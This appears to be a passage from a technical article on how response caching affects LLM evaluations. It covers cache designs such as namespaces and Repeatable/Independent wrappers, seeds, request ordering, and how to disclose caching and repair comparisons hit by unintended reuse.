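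Potamitis and colleagues summarize the savings as about 25% of cost overall, and about 60% when comparing programs or testing variations of one, but their detailed results vary more. In a separate test on three tasks, which they ran only once, costs fell by five-sixths when trying different settings for one program, by 60% when removing parts of a program, and by half when comparing different programs. This pattern makes sense because similar configurations send more of the same requests, but these percentages may not apply to a new experiment.

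For many ordinary benchmarks, the saving would be much lower. The researchers left out methods that answer each question in a single step, because these don't repeat prompts in a way the cache could use. If a benchmark asks 1,000 different questions once per replicate, the cache can't reuse responses within a configuration or between configurations with different system prompts.

To check that the cache didn't distort results, the researchers compared the programs' average quality with and without it over ten runs. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This is reassuring about average scores, but it is weak evidence that the answers were independent, since even copied answers leave the expected average unchanged. Average quality also showed no detectable change when the researchers divided the benchmark into smaller and smaller namespaces, which let different questions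 share more answers. They suggest that users could save money this way, but an evaluator who needs correct confidence intervals would have to account for the shared answers. The better argument for independence within a namespace is that the cache never returns the same stored draw twice there.

That guarantee assumes the prompt and settings fully determine the probabilities of the answers. If the provider updates the model while a list is growing, the list will contain answers from both versions. Program 1 in the example could receive answers 1 to 4 from the old version and answer 5 from the new one.

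Lists also make each answer depend on the order of the requests. If B's second replicate sends its request before the first, it gets answer 1, which A's first replicate used. B's average for the question still uses the same first three answers, but an analysis that pairs A's and B's replicates by number would match the wrong answers. Cache Saver reduces this problem by collecting requests into batches and sorting each batch by a stable identifier, but the order is certain to repeat only if all the waiting requests fit into one batch. Inspect's epoch numbers avoid the problem because epoch 2 always looks up the answer stored for epoch 2.

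If the evaluator gives each repeated run a new namespace but keeps the cache, every run starts at the beginning of the same lists of cached outputs. Ten runs would then show no variation from the model's sampling. To measure that variation, the evaluator has to put all ten runs in one namespace or start each with an empty cache.

### Declaring the intent in the program

Dai and colleagues, who built the cache for SpecFix, argue that namespaces are too rigid. Their design, called Mnimi after the Greek word for memory, puts the choice between repeated and independent answers in the program itself. The programmer places one of two *wrappers*, pieces of code that control access to the model, around it:

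- `Repeatable` starts from the beginning of the stored list each time the program makes a request.
- `Independent` continues from where the previous identical request stopped.

Dai and colleagues give the example of requesting random numbers. With `Repeatable`, the program requests one number and gets 131, then requests two and gets 131 and 561. The programmer then adds `Independent`. The next request for two numbers returns 131 and 561, because the new wrapper starts at the beginning of the list, and the one after that returns 452 and 980. `Independent` only keeps track of its position in a list, but a `Repeatable` cache underneath can save the answers to disk.

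Either pattern in the experiment takes only a line or two of code:

```
store = Repeatable cache on disk

shared first answers:     A uses Independent(store), B uses another Independent(store)
separate first answers:   A and B use the same Independent(store)
```

If the programmer forgets `Independent` and each replicate makes its own request, all six replicates get answer 1. The same program would work if A asked for all three answers in a single request, because `Repeatable` returns different draws within one request. The design therefore keeps draws independent only if the programmer understands how the program requests its replicates.

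The objection to namespaces concerns programs that need repeated draws in some places and independent draws in others. Dai and colleagues describe a guessing game in which the model picks numbers for Alice in one game, Bob in the next, and Alice again in a third. Each game has three rounds, and the first and third rounds use the same range of numbers. A player must repeat a number when the range repeats within a game, but must get independent numbers in a new game. With wrappers for both levels, within a game and between games, the stored lists in the example give Alice 2, 1393 and 2 in her first game, and 68, 1002 and 68 in her second.

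A namespace for each game would do the opposite. Alice would get different draws in the first and third rounds, because a namespace never reuses an answer. Her second game would repeat her first, because separate namespaces share a list. One namespace for everything would make the games independent but would still prevent the cache from reusing a draw within a game, so the programmer would have to save the first round's number outside the cache and reuse it by hand.

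Evaluations can have the same structure. An agent might ask a judge model about one draft at two points in a run, and the evaluator might want the same verdict both times but a fresh one in each replicate. SpecFix also needs both repeated and fresh outputs. It should give a problem description the same score every time, so it gets the programs and tests used for scoring from a `Repeatable` model. It gets each attempt to rewrite the description from an `Independent` model, so that the cache doesn't return a failed rewrite again.

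In the SpecFix test, stored answers halved the cost of the run with 40 candidate programs per description, from $1.68 to $0.84, because an earlier run had stored 20 of the 40. The time spent waiting for the model fell from 2,345 seconds to 868. Together, these two runs and a variation with more tests cost $2.05 with the cache and would have cost $4.14 without it.

Dai and colleagues did not measure whether the cache changed SpecFix's success rate or the variation between independent runs. As with Cache Saver, the argument for statistical correctness is based on how the wrappers work.

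`Independent` also depends on the order of requests. If a programmer adds one extra call near the start of a program, every later call with the same prompt moves one place down the list. The vaccine simulation had the same problem when extra random draws shifted all the later ones. Two versions of a program can therefore stop sharing answers where the evaluator most wants to compare them.

The current version also doesn't yet coordinate access when many parts of a program run at once, and users have to delete old answers themselves. The program must write out the same prompt and settings in exactly the same form each time. If the order of the tools listed in a prompt changes between runs, the cache treats it as a new request, and the evaluator pays for an answer that is already on disk.

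## How should a comparison be run, reported and repaired?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new system prompt works better than the current one, the baseline. The benchmark has 200 questions, and each prompt gets five replicates per question, for 2,000 answers in all. A few decisions before the first request can prevent most caching problems. No one appears to have tested these precautions as a package, and the support for them varies:

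| Decision | In this comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Independent or coupled answers | Independent | Statistical theory |
| Seeds | A different seed for every request | Experiments |
| Order of requests | Random within pairs | Experiments on server history |
| Cache labels | Run, configuration, question and replicate | Documented failures |
| Scoring | A separate step that reads saved answers | Documented failures |
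| Model | One dated version from one host | Reasoned recommendation |
| Unexpected cache hit | Stops the run | Reasoned recommendation |

### Setting up the run

The evaluator first chooses between independent and coupled answers, because this determines what the configurations may share. The two prompts differ from the first request on, so neither configuration can reuse the other's stored answers. They could share random draws if the evaluator controlled the sampler, but many hosted services don't allow that control, and the benefit for long answers is uncertain. Independent answers are therefore the simpler choice. On the constructed benchmark with evenly spread difficulty, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.8 points if the new prompt helped about equally on every question. A real gain of 5 points would then have about an 80% chance of reaching significance.

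Configurations can still share their inputs. *RINI* (2026), an experiment on proposals written by language models, used shared caches to give all conditions identical source texts, but it kept the text and feedback generated under one condition out of the others.

The harness can use one label to keep both the cached answers and the random draws separate:

```
label = run + configuration + question + replicate
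seed  = hash(label)        # for coupled draws, leave out configuration
key   = hash(full request + label)

if key is in cache and this is not a declared restart:
    stop the run and report the hit
```

If an agent calls the model several times per question, the label also needs a call number. Because the run's name is in the key, cache hits should occur only when the evaluator restarts an interrupted run. Any other hit means two requests have the same label. Looking for unexpected hits can't detect replay on the provider's server, so the evaluator still needs an A/A test and a screen for duplicate texts.

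Separate seeds matter even without a cache. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), the software's fixed seed produced only four distinct live runs across 24 test states. The researchers also ran a version with a separate seed for each state.

The harness should save each raw answer with its full request, label, time, response ID and any model version the provider reports. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilities are consistent, stores the model, provider, configuration, question and repeat number with every response. It then rebuilds its records from the saved answers.

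If the model reads live information, the harness should save that as well. *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) reports a test in which an agent read current Wikipedia pages. Reusing stored computations first appeared to reduce the number of correct answers, out of 153, by 12, 4, 9 and 6 with two, three, four and five agents. In a later run, which read Wikipedia on a different day, the reductions were 7, 3, 4 and 11. With Wikipedia turned off, repeated runs agreed on every question.

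### Ordering the requests

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, compared the cost of running a coding agent alone and with each of three tools meant to save tokens. For each combination of task, model, effort level and repetition, they ran all four versions in random order, each from an identical fresh copy of the code.

The prompt comparison can use the same design, with 1,000 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one replicate of one question, and the prompt that goes first is chosen at random. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the update then affects both prompts about equally. If all the baseline requests went first, it would affect only the new prompt. Mixing the requests also makes it less likely that other traffic on a shared server will affect mainly one prompt.

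Random order can limit the damage from an outage too. Li sent requests to the judge models in random order. When one judge stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 cases, this helped spread the missing verdicts across tasks and agents. But random order couldn't spread failures caused by particular prompts, and another judge's first 15 failures fell on only nine tasks.

Running configurations close together has a drawback, because one run can use prompt beginnings that another left in the provider's prefix cache. This was a serious concern for Weinberger and Hozez because they were measuring costs, and cache reads and writes made up about 80% of the bill. The typical gap between runs was 10.8 seconds, and every gap was shorter than the cache's five-minute lifetime, so they couldn't separate the runs by time.

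The researchers looked for signs of carryover between runs. The cost differences did not depend significantly on whether a tool ran before or after the baseline. Later runs in a group also wrote slightly more to the cache than the first run, whereas reuse should have made them write less. The researchers still list carryover as a limitation because these checks can't rule it out.

That caution is justified. The most aggressive tool raised costs by 6.8%, but the 95% interval for the effect of run order on its cost difference was −2.3 to 18.0 percentage points. The data therefore can't rule out an order effect larger than the tool's measured effect.

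Carryover matters less when a comparison measures answer quality, because a prefix cache does not copy answers. Resetting the cache takes little time on a server that the evaluator controls. In the tests in *Same Request, Different Answer*, restarting the server took 2.2 seconds, and turning off llama.cpp's store of whole conversations raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds.

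Once both sets of answers have been generated, the evaluator can score them with the same program. Weinberger and Hozez found five kinds of fault in their automatic scorers before the final set of tasks. They fixed the faults, rescored the stored outputs of all four versions, and recorded the new scores alongside the old ones. Rescoring only the version with suspicious results could have created a new bias.

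### Is a fresh final run worth the cost?

By the time the evaluator chooses a final prompt, the cache may already contain answers from development. Suppose testing the baseline and ten new prompts, with five replicates each, took 11,000 calls. A fresh run of the baseline and the best new prompt would add 2,000 calls, or 18%.

Generating fresh answers for the winning prompt removes the bias that comes from choosing it by its score. If all ten prompts were equally good, luck in the answers would give each score a standard error of about 1.3 points on these questions, and the highest score would be, on average, about 2 points above that prompt's true level. Reusing the winner's answers would keep that excess in the reported score. Even after a fresh run, the prompt might still suit these 200 questions better than other questions, which only a test on new questions could show.

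The evaluator has less reason to regenerate the baseline's answers, because they didn't pick the baseline for its high score. The old answers remain valid if the model, settings and questions have not changed, and reusing them halves the number of answers to generate in the final run. But reuse also keeps any chance error in the baseline's score.

A spot check that reruns 40 baseline questions five times each would take only 200 calls, but on the constructed benchmark the difference in score between old and new answers would have a standard error of about 4.1 points. The check would probably detect a loss like the 15 points caused by an outdated token limit, but it could easily miss a change in the model that shifts its score by 5 points.

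When answers are short, it is usually worth regenerating the outputs of both configurations. When each attempt is an agent run that lasts for hours, a reasonable compromise is to regenerate the winner's outputs, reuse the baseline's and disclose the reuse.

### What to disclose

A few lines are enough to tell readers how the prompt comparison used caching:

```
Cache key       model, host, messages, tools, all generation settings,
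                run, configuration, question, replicate
Cache hits      baseline 0 of 1,000; new prompt 40 of 1,000,
                all from this run after a restart
Oldest answer   generated on the first day of the final run
Seeds           hash of run, configuration, question and replicate
Server          hosted; prefix caching on; response cache unknown;
                no identical answers in 4,000 same-question pairs
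```

The report should give the hit rate for each configuration separately. An overall rate of 50% could mean that half of each configuration's answers were cached, or that all of the baseline's were and none of the new prompt's were. *Same Request, Different Answer* recommends that evaluators who run their own server report the serving program and its version, the precision of the weights, and the settings of every server cache.

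Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) provide a useful example of disclosure in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, which tests how well models answer questions about a person when five sources, such as a planner and an activity tracker, disagree. Their cache key is a hash of the model name, the system prompt and the user prompt. They set the temperature to 0, left settings such as top-p at the provider's defaults, and retried failed or empty responses up to six times. They also explain which results the released cache can reproduce and which require new model calls.

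This key is enough for the study's comparisons because the configurations differ in their models or prompts, and each model's reasoning setting stays the same throughout. For example, one system prompt describes each source's typical bias and another does not. The study's four random seeds create different data about the people, so running them doesn't require repeated answers to the same prompt.

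The key would not be enough for some natural extensions of the study. If someone tested GPT-5.4 at a lower reasoning effort, the cache would return the answers from the highest effort. A request for five replicates would return one answer five times, although fresh answers can differ even at temperature 0. The key also has no host or date, so the cache would return old answers even if the model behind the same name had changed. Readers can work out these limits because Yang and colleagues disclose the key.

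*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a study of models that select papers for medical reviews, reports a narrower cache key that contains the ID of the paper being screened, the mode, an intermediate decision and the model name, but not the prompt's text. If someone reworded the prompt without renaming the mode, the cache would return answers to the old wording. Readers can use the released cache to replay the 600 main runs in an hour.

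Publishing raw responses can expose private information. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), which tests whether a model adopts false claims, found account and workspace identifiers in its response records. It recommends releasing an edited copy with a list linking each public file to a hash of its private original.

### Repairing a comparison

An evaluator who finds unintended reuse of cached outputs after reporting a result should preserve the files, confirm the cause, trace the affected results, regenerate what is needed, and publish both the original and corrected versions. We recommend this order based on reasoning. The examples come from corrections of several kinds of research error, most of which did not involve a response cache.

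The evaluator should copy the cache, answers, scores and code before changing anything. Li could not go back to the original file of individual verdicts, because newer data had overwritten it. Only its totals and checksum remained, so the final analysis had to use the cached verdicts.

Regenerating answers before finding the cause could repeat the fault. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) noticed that two programs had recorded different internal states of a model for the same inputs. They suspected that inputs processed together had affected each other's results, so they processed 64 inputs in four different groupings. The states were identical each time. The cause was a sorting error that had stored most results under the wrong input.

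The evaluator then traces every published number to the answers behind it. *VarRate* (2026), a study of compressing models' stored computations, shows why separate result files help. A script combined results from several models whose files used the same names for methods and tasks. In 18 of 24 table cells that reused earlier results, another model's score overwrote the correct one, and one score of 100 became 73.09. The original files were intact, so the researchers could correct the table without repeating those tests. They could also show that the error did not affect other tables, which they had assembled separately.

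In the prompt comparison, which figures survive depends on the kind of reuse:

| Published figure | Replicates were copies | New prompt read the baseline's answers | Baseline read answers from an old setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's average | Survives | Survives | Valid only for the old setting |
| Baseline's standard error | May be too small | Survives | Valid only for the old setting |
| Baseline's pass@5 | Fails | Survives | Valid only for the old setting |
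| New prompt's average | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Difference between prompts | Survives, but may need a wider interval | Fails | Fails |

These verdicts follow from the statistics of shared answers. Suppose the evaluator reported a 5-point gain and treated all 2,000 answers as independent, but each set of five replicates contained five copies of one answer. The published 95% interval would be about 0.6 to 9.4 points. Keeping one answer per question for each prompt and pairing the answers by question would give an interval of about −3 to 13 points. The best estimate would still be 5 points, but the evidence would no longer show that the new prompt is better.

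That correction requires no new answers, but to restore the planned precision, the evaluator would need 1,600 more, which is four per question for each prompt. If the model has changed since the original run, the evaluator should regenerate all 2,000 answers to avoid mixing two versions.

A correction can change a comparison greatly even when it mainly affects one side. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan a year of experiments, reran all 192 baseline trials after finding a fault. For affected agent runs, the researchers replayed the recorded conversations, checked that 559 outgoing messages matched the originals exactly, and continued with 988 live calls. The models' results barely changed, but the baseline's average rose from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square meter. Three differences became statistically significant, one gain lost significance, and another set of losses disappeared.

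The evaluator also has to repeat any later steps that depended on the faulty answers. After replacing its placeholder answers, *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* recalculated the score thresholds for reusing an answer, because the old ones didn't fit the new scores. One method's results improved, while another was worse than doing nothing at most settings. The researchers generated the replacement answers with a DeepSeek model because they had no access to the Llama model they had meant to use. In a comparison between models, such a substitution would change what was being tested.

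Publishing the original and corrected results side by side lets readers see what the repair changed. If the right correction is uncertain, the report can show the results of several. In *Native Dual Pools or Shared Paging?* (2026), a study of memory use on model servers, one run completed only 299 of 300 requests, and the researchers repeated that run alone about 15 hours later. With the repeated run included, 20 of 22 statistical tests were significant. Leaving it out gave the same count, but treating every comparison that depended on it as unusable reduced the count to 16.
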